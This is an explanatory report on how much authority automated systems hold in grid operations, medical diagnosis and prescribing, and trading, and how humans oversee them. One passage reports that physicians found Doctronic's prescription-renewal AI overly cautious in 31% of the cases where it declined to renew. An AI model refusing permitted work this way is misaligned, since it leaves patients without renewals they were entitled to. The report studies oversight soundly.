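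Automatic generation control works in seconds and leaves slightly more room for people. A control area, the part of the grid that one operator keeps in balance, calculates its *area control error* every few seconds. Leaving out a small correction for meter errors, this is

ACE = (*N*ₐ − *N*ₛ) − 10*B*(*f*ₐ − *f*ₛ)

where *N*ₐ and *N*ₛ are the actual and scheduled net exports in megawatts, and *f*ₐ and *f*ₛ are the actual and scheduled frequencies. *B* is a negative number that expresses how much help the area owes its neighbours when frequency is off, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. Suppose *B* is −100, exports are exactly on schedule, and frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60. The error is then −20 megawatts, which means the area should generate 20 megawatts more. The program divides this among the plants that have agreed to follow its signals. The operator is on the loop and can suspend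 the program if, say, a broken meter is feeding it false flows. Nobody could approve each signal, since the next one follows within seconds.

### Dispatch, and what fifteen minutes are worth

Every few minutes, dispatch software looks for the cheapest way to meet demand with the plants already running. In *security-constrained* dispatch, the plan must also keep the grid within its limits if any single important line or plant fails.

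Suppose a city needs 300 megawatts. Plant A, far away, can supply all of it at $20 per megawatt-hour. Plant B, in the city, can supply up to 200 megawatts at $50. Two identical lines connect A to the city, and each can carry 200 megawatts. If A supplied everything, each line would carry a comfortable 150. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry 300, far above its limit. The software therefore has to solve the following problem, where *a* and *b* are the outputs of the two plants:

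minimise 20*a* + 50*b*, subject to *a* + *b* = 300, *a* ≤ 200 and 0 ≤ *b* ≤ 200.

The answer is 200 megawatts from A and 100 from B. This costs $9,000 an hour, compared with $6,000 if A ran alone, so the city pays an extra $3,000 an hour for protection against losing a line. One more megawatt costs $50 in the city and $20 at plant A, which is why many markets set different prices at the two places.

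The 200-megawatt limit assumes that the surviving line can never carry more, even briefly. But lines take time to heat up, so engineers often give them a higher short-term rating. If each line can carry 250 megawatts for 15 minutes, A can run at 250 as long as B can raise its output by 50 megawatts in that time. Operators could also use a remedial action scheme that instantly cuts 100 megawatts of generation at A and 100 megawatts of demand from customers who have agreed to this.

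| What happens if a line fails | Plant A (MW) | Plant B (MW) | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further is necessary | 200 | 100 | $9,000 |
| Operators have 15 minutes to shift 50 MW from A to B | 250 | 50 | $7,500 |
| A scheme instantly cuts supply and demand by 100 MW | 300 | 0 | $6,000 |

In this example, relying on people to act within 15 minutes saves $1,500 an hour. The automatic scheme saves $3,000 an hour, before any payment to the customers, but if it fails, the surviving line carries 300 megawatts and may disconnect before anyone can respond. Engineers and regulators choose among the three rows when they set the line limits and approve the scheme, long before an operator comes on shift. In doing so, they decide how much to trust people and machines in an emergency.

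Operators can't check the calculation for a real grid by hand, so they compare the result with what they expect and correct the inputs, for example by raising the demand forecast when a storm arrives early. They can also order a plant to run at a different level. In some control rooms a dispatcher approves each result before it goes out (a human "in the loop"), while in others the result goes out unless somebody blocks it (a human "on the loop").

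Sometimes the software produces no answer. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, also oversees reliability in much of the western United States under the name RC West. On 27 July 2026, according to CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee Q3 Public Session* (2026), simulations of failures between two utilities in New Mexico and Texas did not converge, meaning the program found no stable solution to its equations. This can indicate an approaching voltage collapse or just bad data. RC West declared the area insecure and issued an operating instruction. Five days later, wildfires affected transmission lines in the Northwest, and the response to the overloads included cutting off customers.

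### Tomorrow's plants and next month's repairs

If plant B takes eight hours to start, somebody has to decide the day before whether the city will need it. If the forecast is 200 megawatts and demand turns out to be 300, an operator who has left B off must either run the lines beyond their secure limit or cut off a third of the demand.

Day-ahead commitment is harder to compute than dispatch because each plant is either on or off. With 100 plants and 24 hours, there are 2²⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, most of them useless. Solvers rule out large groups of patterns at once and usually stop when the best plan so far is provably close to the cheapest possible. EPRI ran a competition, due to close in March 2026, to see whether machine learning could do this faster on data from the Irish power system. A wrong plan does limited damage if someone notices it in time, because operators can still start fast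 plants during the day.

American market operators usually run the commitment program centrally. In most of Europe, companies sell power through exchanges and decide which of their own plants to run. The exchanges ignore most of the line limits inside each price zone, so the transmission company then orders some plants to produce more and others to produce less to prevent overloads. The human work of keeping the flows secure therefore comes later in Europe, when less time is left.

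Outage planning gives people the most time to decide. If one of the two lines in the example needs repairs, plant A's whole supply will depend on the other. The planner should choose a week when the city needs less than 200 megawatts, because plant B can supply that much alone. In a week with a demand of 300 megawatts, no software could find a secure dispatch. An error in a maintenance request, such as the wrong line or date, carries over into the day-ahead and real-time programs, where people have less time to find it.

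### What operators must and may do

In North America, people in certain control-room positions must hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an examination and keep through continuing training. Under NERC's standards, a transmission operator must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Power plants and local utilities must follow these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. An operator can therefore overrule the market's schedule and order a utility to disconnect customers.

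Texas operators used this authority on 15 February 2021. Extreme cold had pushed demand to 69 gigawatts, against the 67 expected in an extreme winter (Kroposki, 2025, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*), and many power plants had failed. Frequency fell below 59.4 hertz and stayed there for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, relays at power stations could have begun to disconnect them, which would probably have brought down the whole grid. Frequency stopped falling just short of 59.3 hertz, where automatic disconnection of customers starts. Engineers had set both thresholds years earlier, but the operators on shift had to act within minutes, and they ordered utilities to cut off enough customers for frequency to recover.

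European rules are similar in substance, but each transmission company trains and certifies its own control-room staff under a 2017 EU regulation. Another 2017 regulation requires each company to prepare a defence plan for emergencies. In continental Europe, the plan must include automatically disconnecting customers in steps as grid frequency falls from 49 to 48 hertz, up to a total of roughly 45% of demand. As in North America, people design the scheme and relays carry it out.

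No certificate exists for software that advises or replaces an operator. Choi's presentation *Control Room of the Future*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, lists "Does AI follow NERC certification?" among the open questions. A NERC white paper from November 2024 partly answered this by advising that the operator should have the final input on actions that AI generates. This makes sense for dispatch, commitment and outages, but for anything faster, an operator can have the final input only on the settings.

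The binding rules that followed concern AI mainly as a consumer of electricity. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other "computational loads" by the end of the year. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* explains that the order was issued because these customers can change their demand almost instantly, and NERC has seen large drops and swings within seconds, which leave operators little or no time to respond. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposals in November.

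Guidance on AI as an operator's tool is still voluntary. Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, rates AI as a moderate risk. *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk Dziho gave for Texas RE (2026), recommended having people review AI recommendations and fitting AI into NERC's existing rules. When operators review AI recommendations separately, they may miss problems that arise between them. For example, RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes simulations in which overall performance declined when more operators used AI.

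### California's outage reviewers

CAISO has gone further than most grid operators in using language-model agents for daily work, starting with outage planning, where there is more time to make decisions. As RC West, it receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 conference panel. Khuhro is an executive at Open Access Technology International (OATI), which sells the software, Genie, but CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan presented the results at the panel.

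An outage request names the equipment and the dates and often includes free-text notes. Reviewers used to read the notes for words that signal a problem, look up earlier outages and operating procedures, enter data into CAISO's software and run calculations. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes AI agents that divide up this work. One uses CAISO's own dictionary to find important terms and flags discrepancies, another finds similar outages in the records, and a third writes a nightly summary. OATI built the agents separately so that staff could test each one alone, and as of July 2025 they were testing four.

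According to Khuhro, the system is in production and analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. It checks the modelling and the effect on the market, compares each request with past ones, and finishes the report before the reviewers start their day. Other agents answer questions about procedures, with citations, and monitor critical outages as conditions change. Reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and keep final authority.

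*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own article by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, dates from the pilot. It confirms that the operators decide and that the AI's suggestions are advisory. It also explains that CAISO checks every request because a single error can be costly. The article describes what the tool is expected to do if it meets its targets but contains no results, so the eight-minute figure rests on OATI's report.

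Genie takes eight minutes for 500 requests, or about one second each. The manual review takes roughly 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages, or about three and a half minutes per request if it covers all 700 new ones. The ratio between these times, about 200 to 1, doesn't measure how much faster the full review is, because people still have to read Genie's report and decide. When the pilot began, CAISO wanted first to measure the total time its staff spend on reviews, and Latitude Media reported that CAISO was still working out the baseline. CAISO and OATI have not published the total review time with Genie in use.

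They have not published any error rates either, so it is unclear how many faulty requests Genie misses and how many sound ones it flags by mistake. It is also unclear how often reviewers overrule Genie, how often they are right to do so, or whether fewer bad requests now reach the real-time control room.

The problems that Genie fails to flag matter most. Suppose that 10 of 500 requests contain a serious problem, that reviewers working without Genie would find 9 of them, and that Genie flags 8. If the reviewers deal correctly with all 8, they have to find one of the other 2 to do as well as before, so their catch rate on unflagged problems can fall from 90% to 50% before the tool does harm. If Genie flagged only 6, they would have to find 3 of the other 4. The first case leaves a generous margin, but in Skitka's cockpit experiment, students with a computer aid missed far more of the events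 that it failed to announce than students without one.

An audience member at the panel asked how to test for missed events. Khuhro summarises the answer as comparing the AI with classical methods, validating it separately for each use and each area, and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. The comparisons would provide the missing numbers if CAISO published them. The second line of defence depends on how much attention reviewers give to requests without a flag, and a tool meant to save time may reduce that attention.

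Publishing such numbers is not difficult. For a classroom example, Dziho trained a small model to predict which points on a test network were at risk of abnormal voltage. It found 16 of the 21 risky points and raised 2 false alarms among 24 normal ones. Its overall accuracy was 84%, a figure that doesn't show that the model missed nearly a quarter of the risky points.

### Alarm assistants and other pilots

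Several American laboratories are working on tools to help operators in real time, when there is less room for error than in outage planning. An ordinary storm can set off many alarms, and the National Laboratory of the Rockies is designing its assistant, eGridGPT, to handle loads such as 1,000 an hour, according to Kroposki. eGridGPT combines a language model with a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the grid on which it can try out actions. For outage studies, the laboratory aims to run 1,000 scenarios in half an hour.

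A related alarm tool requires the operator's approval before each step. In the example on the slides, the steps are restarting a data link, recalculating the power flows and redispatching generation. This is human-in-the-loop control, at level five on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale. A needless recalculation wastes only a little time, but a needless redispatch changes the output of real power plants. An operator who has just approved several harmless steps may approve the dangerous one out of habit, so it would be safer to let the tool recalculate without approval and require approval only for actions that change the grid.

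EPRI has put a public demonstration of its alarm assistant, aLLarMa, online. Operators ask it questions in plain English, such as which alarms keep switching on and off. It keeps the grid data separate from the language model. EPRI says this eliminates invented answers, but its slides include no test results to support the claim. The first versions mainly found and explained alarms. In 2026 EPRI added basic suggested actions, which moved the tool from analysing information to selecting a response.

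At the panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) reported that language models refer to types of grid data that do not exist and sometimes write a query in the wrong computer language. Anderson's remedy is to have the model test the recommended action in conventional power-flow software before showing it to the operator. This catches actions that would overload a line in the simulation, but not actions based on out-of-date measurements, because theulation uses the same data. Anderson therefore considers fresh, well-managed data essential.

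PNNL is also testing AI tools with Amazon in a replica control room, including tools for deciding which lines to switch off during wildfires (AZoM, *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*). The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

How much authority such tools should have in an emergency is still unsettled. Kroposki says operators most need help in emergencies, and lists automation "especially in emergency condition" among the functions of a future control room. The argument for automation is that people have the least time then. But emergencies are rare, so there are few examples to train a model on, and Choi lists extreme cases outside the training data as one of the obstacles. Relays and remedial action schemes already act alone in emergencies, but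 they follow short rules that engineers can test one by one. Engineers cannot test a language model's responses to every combination of alarms.

Before these tools are given more authority, a laboratory could at least measure how they affect operators. PNNL's *EIOC 20th Webinar Series Human Factors Research* describes a suitable method. In simulator training with four utilities, a trainer occasionally interrupted the exercise with questions that tested how well the operators understood the situation. Running the same exercise with and without an alarm assistant set to miss a few important alarms would show whether operators still notice them.

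## When may medical software act without a clinician?

Grid engineers automate decisions mainly because people are too slow to make them. In medicine, a doctor usually has time to read an eye photograph or renew a prescription, and the argument for leaving the doctor out is that doctors are scarce and expensive. Regulators therefore have to judge which of the doctors' checks patients can safely do without.

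### Advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, much depends on whether software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitors.
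2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline, allergies and kidney results behind the suggestion can meet all four conditions. The program that looks for bleeding in head scans fails the first, even though a radiologist also reads the scan. An app that advises patients directly fails the third.

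The FDA issued its current interpretation of these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one answer instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA will no longer enforce the device rules where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible, since adding bad options to the list would not help doctors. But a doctor who sees a single suggestion has less reason to think of alternatives, so the fourth condition matters more.

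That condition is about whether a doctor *can* check the advice. A company can meet it through design and labelling, without measuring how often doctors catch mistakes. Skitka's cockpit experiment showed that people don't always check, even when they can.

If software counts as a device, its maker must state an intended use and give the FDA evidence for it. The stated use determines how much the software may do alone. The FDA has authorised most image-reading programs to assist radiologists or reorder their queue, and only a few to give a result without a clinician's interpretation. A company could in principle sell the same model for either use. The important evidence is how well doctors perform with the software if it assists them, and how well it performs alone if it is autonomous.

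### Updates planned in advance

Companies can change a program after authorisation by retraining its model. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will retrain and test each new version, and assesses the risks. If a new version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without applying again.

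The changes have to stay within the plan and normally within the software's intended use. A company might plan to retrain an eye-screening program for a new camera, but turning a program that assists clinicians into one that acts without them would require a new application. The cut-off for sending cases to a doctor also needs to be controlled, because a small change to it can move many cases from doctors to the machine even if the model stays the same.

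### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices anything. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images.

A member of staff in an ordinary clinic photographs each retina twice. The software checks image quality and prompts staff to retake photographs if necessary. Patients go to an eye specialist if the software finds more than mild retinal disease or if their images remain unreadable. The others return for another test in 12 months. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of the retinal disease. It excludes people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, who need to see a doctor anyway.

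*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten sites. The system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild diabetic retinopathy, correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, and could read the images of 96.1% of participants.

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 have the disease. At these rates, the software refers about 39 people because their images are unreadable and another 164 people, of whom 84 have the disease and 80 are false alarms. Specialists then examine about 200 people instead of 1,000 and can correct the false alarms. The software tells the other 800 or so to return in a year, including about 12 who have the disease. No clinician looks at those 12, so their main protection is the next yearly test. This is reasonable when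 a disease usually advances slowly, but not for an emergency such as a brain bleed.

Without an autonomous AI test, many patients would not be tested at all. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an immediate AI test or an ordinary referral to an eye doctor. All 81 in the AI group completed the test, while only 18 of the 83 in the referral group completed an eye exam within six months. But only 16 of the 25 who tested positive in the AI group went on to see an eye doctor, and a rule requiring referral can't help patients who don't go.

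### Insulin every five minutes

Automated insulin delivery is the medical case that most resembles grid control. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and nobody could approve that many adjustments. Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness and can't be removed from the body, whereas too little usually takes hours to cause harm.

The FDA authorised Control-IQ in 2019 for insulin pumps made by Tandem Diabetes Care. The software predicts glucose half an hour ahead. The patient and doctor set a normal background rate of insulin, and in its standard mode the software adjusts that rate as follows.

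| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps the normal rate |
| Above 160 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour |

The extra dose is only 60% of the full correction calculated from the patient's settings. If one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and the prediction is 230, reaching the target of 110 would take three units. The pump gives 1.8 units, minus an allowance for insulin that is still working. If the prediction is wrong, the patient has received at most 60% of a full correction, and the pump has an hour of new measurements before it can give another extra dose.

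Patients still enter meals into the pump because the software reacts too slowly to cover them by itself. If the sensor signal disappears for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to its normal background rate, even if the patient is asleep.

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested the system in a trial of 168 patients, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Patients using the system increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, while the others stayed at 59%.

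Frequent returns to manual control are a burden, however. For example, an earlier pump, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, left automatic mode if it had delivered insulin at its upper or lower limit for too long. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 young users of the pump. About 30% of them had given up automatic mode within six months, losing its benefits as well as its risks.

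### Reporting normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It looks for 75 kinds of abnormality. If it is highly confident that there are none, it issues a final report that the image is normal. It leaves every other image to a radiologist. Before ChestLink sends reports alone at a hospital, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's old images, and then radiologists check its reports for a time.

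In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran the software on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Expert chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the images abnormal and 429 normal. The software would have held back 1,090 of the abnormal images for a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%. The hospitals' original reports had identified only about 72% of the abnormal images.

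Even with these figures, the software would have reported only 130 images as normal on its own, and 10 of those, about one in 13, were abnormal. It would have saved radiologists less than a tenth of their reading. Both numbers reflect the patients, most of whom had something wrong with their chest. In a clinic where most X-rays are normal, the software would report more images on its own, and a smaller share of those reports would be wrong.

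Counting misses also doesn't measure how serious they are. In a 2024 study of a different program, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner and colleagues found that the software's misses were on average more serious than radiologists' misses. A hospital that accepts as many misses from software as from radiologists may therefore be accepting more harm to patients.

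### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for people in Utah. State law reserves this task for licensed clinicians, so the state agreed to suspend enforcement of certain rules for 12 months. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

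A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and checks a national network of prescription records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over. Otherwise the patient answers questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. The software then applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a physician.

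The signed agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10% each month.

The list of permitted medicines had 191 drugs, so 250 patients would have provided little more than one renewal per drug on average. The state later tightened this rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must approve the move to phase two. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

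Even 250 is a small sample for detecting rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, a batch of 250 would contain no dangerous ones 78% of the time. If physicians find no dangerous renewals in a batch, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Reviewing renewals after they go out, as in phase two, helps most when harm develops slowly. A physician who finds a week later that a patient needed a blood test can still call the patient, but may be too late to prevent harm from two drugs that interact on the first day.

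Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved.

The 97% figure overstates how often physicians agreed with the software. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91, and the second approved about 6 of the other 9. No second physician reviewed the 91, though one might have objected to some of them, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information that the AI had collected. They might not have known if the AI had failed to ask about something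 important.

Critics are mainly concerned that the software may lack information it needs. According to an article by Jaiswal and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), public documents do not show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests. The software asks patients about their tests, but a patient may not know that a result was abnormal, and the system can't refer a patient because of a result it doesn't have. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) in May, the state considered requiring access to health records. It later listed improved record requirements among the pilot's enhancements in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board.

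The software seems cautious. Physicians thought it overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription. A founder of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That change would save physicians' time, but it would make the earlier agreement rates a poor guide to the new version. An FDA change plan would have required the company to specify such a change, and the test for it, in advance.

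Nonalgorithmic also gives more recent figures, for January to September, from an October report by the Utah radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter, compared with 72% in the early results, probably because many requests ended before the AI reached a clinical decision. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. This is at least 2% of the reviewed renewals if those were the ones the AI completed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state.

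Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal. The pilot's initial term ended in October 2026. The office can grant two 12-month extensions, but neither is automatic. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available on 19 November.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board called in April for the immediate suspension of the state's AI prescription pilot, partly because nobody had consulted the board, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state refused, arguing that the pilot was safe because a physician reviewed every decision. That argument will no longer apply once a group of medicines enters phase two.

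Each renewal will still carry a licensed physician's name at that stage. But the agreement suspends the licensing division's enforcement of several conduct rules against physicians whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that suspension.

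Utah's waiver also covers only state law. Doctronic's software deals with patients directly and acts on its own conclusions, so it does not look like the advice to professionals that Congress exempted. But the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

Utah has since gone beyond renewals with a pilot that Nolla Health began in October, in which AI writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month. The batches are smaller than Doctronic's, but the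 likely harm is also smaller, mostly redness and peeling. Nolla also met with the medical board before the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

### One reader or two: the Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on AI in screening comes from the MASAI trial in southern Sweden, which kept a radiologist on every case. Software decided whether one radiologist or the usual two would read each mammogram.

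The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-scoring images the software also marked suspicious areas. Under the trial's registered plan, they were to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the software's alarm was obviously false. The radiologists made the decision themselves in all other cases.

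Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary reading by two radiologists without AI, then followed them for two years to count *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers matter because they include tumours that the readers missed, as well as fast-growing ones that appeared later. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported the interval cancers.

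| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women with a false alarm | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but this could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat the new arrangement as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result just met that standard.

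The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the number of interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Some of the other 65 may reflect chance differences between the groups. Others were probably cancers that the next screening would have found, which were therefore treated earlier, or cancers that would never have caused trouble, whose treatment was unnecessary. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were still confined to the milk ducts, a type that more often remains harmless. Later screening rounds should help distinguish these explanations.

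The AI group in MASAI differed from the other group in the number of readers, the scores, the marks and the instructions for the highest-risk women, so the result supports adopting these changes together. The trial measured the errors left after review, but not how often radiologists noticed a cancer that the software had scored as low risk (the catch rate in the earlier formula) or dismissed a correct mark (the rate of false overrides). Measuring those rates takes experiments in which researchers deliberately give readers wrong AI advice. MASAI also didn't test letting software clear mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination.

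### Choosing between the program and the clinician

A Google team had earlier proposed CoDoC, a system that decides case by case whether to use the AI's answer or the clinician's (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*). It would leave many mammograms to software.

CoDoC uses the AI program's risk score, not the image, to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or send the case to a clinician. It learns from past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the AI or the clinician was more often right. Suppose the AI was right on 99.8% of mammograms with very low scores and clinicians on 99.5%, but the AI was right on only 80% of those with middling scores and clinicians on 90%. CoDoC would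 accept the AI's answer on the first group and send the second to clinicians. This is a simple form of learning to defer that a hospital can add to a program it has bought, without retraining the program.

On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. When tested with five commercial programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false alarms by 5 to 15% for three of them without missing more cases.

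The study was retrospective. The clinicians had given their opinions during ordinary work, when they saw easy and hard cases together and did not know that a rule would later choose among their answers. In a clinic using CoDoC, they would see mostly uncertain cases, which might change their accuracy and speed. Like the hypothetical bank, the hospital would need to keep sampling the cases left to the machine.

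Larger studies since then have tested simpler rules and kept radiologists involved in every case. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women in Germany, where two radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists could choose to use software that labelled some images as normal and warned them if they were about to clear an image it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, although this was not a randomised trial. The software gave 3,959 warnings. Radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

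## How do markets and banks limit what algorithms may do alone?

Trading software may send more than a thousand orders a second, too many for traders to check each one the way a radiologist can recheck a mammogram before anyone acts on it. Traders set limits in advance instead, much as grid engineers choose the settings of a relay. A bank deciding on a loan has hours or days, so it can refer individual cases to a person, and European law often gives applicants the right to ask for this.

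### Limits on each order

A US broker is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, including its customers' trading. But some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, banned this with a rule that brokers had to follow from July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why the checks must come before the order. If a malfunctioning algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

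The SEC's Market Access Rule (15c3-5) requires a broker's controls to reject an order if its price or size is outside set limits, if it looks like a duplicate, or if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. Suppose a fund's program tries to buy 10,000 shares that are trading at $20. The broker's software first checks the price, so a bid of $200 would fail. It then compares the order's value, $200,000, with a maximum of $1 million. Finally, it adds the order to everything else the fund has outstanding. If the fund has already used $19.9 million of a $20 million limit, the software rejects the order even though it passed the first two checks.

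A limit on the running total of orders stops a runaway program. Each order in the SEC's example is worth only $6,000 and would pass the price and size checks. Together the orders come to $6 million a second, so a $20 million limit would stop the program in just over three seconds. If a person had to stop it instead and took half a minute, $180 million in orders would already have gone out.

The EU equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which Britain copied into its own law when it left the EU. RTS 6 requires similar checks and adds a cap on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

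Under RTS 6, someone chosen by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update, though people don't approve the algorithm's orders. Before deployment, the firm must also cap the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses.

A trader who thinks a block is mistaken can't lift it alone. The firm may let a blocked order through only for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. At Citigroup, only the hard blocks had this kind of protection.

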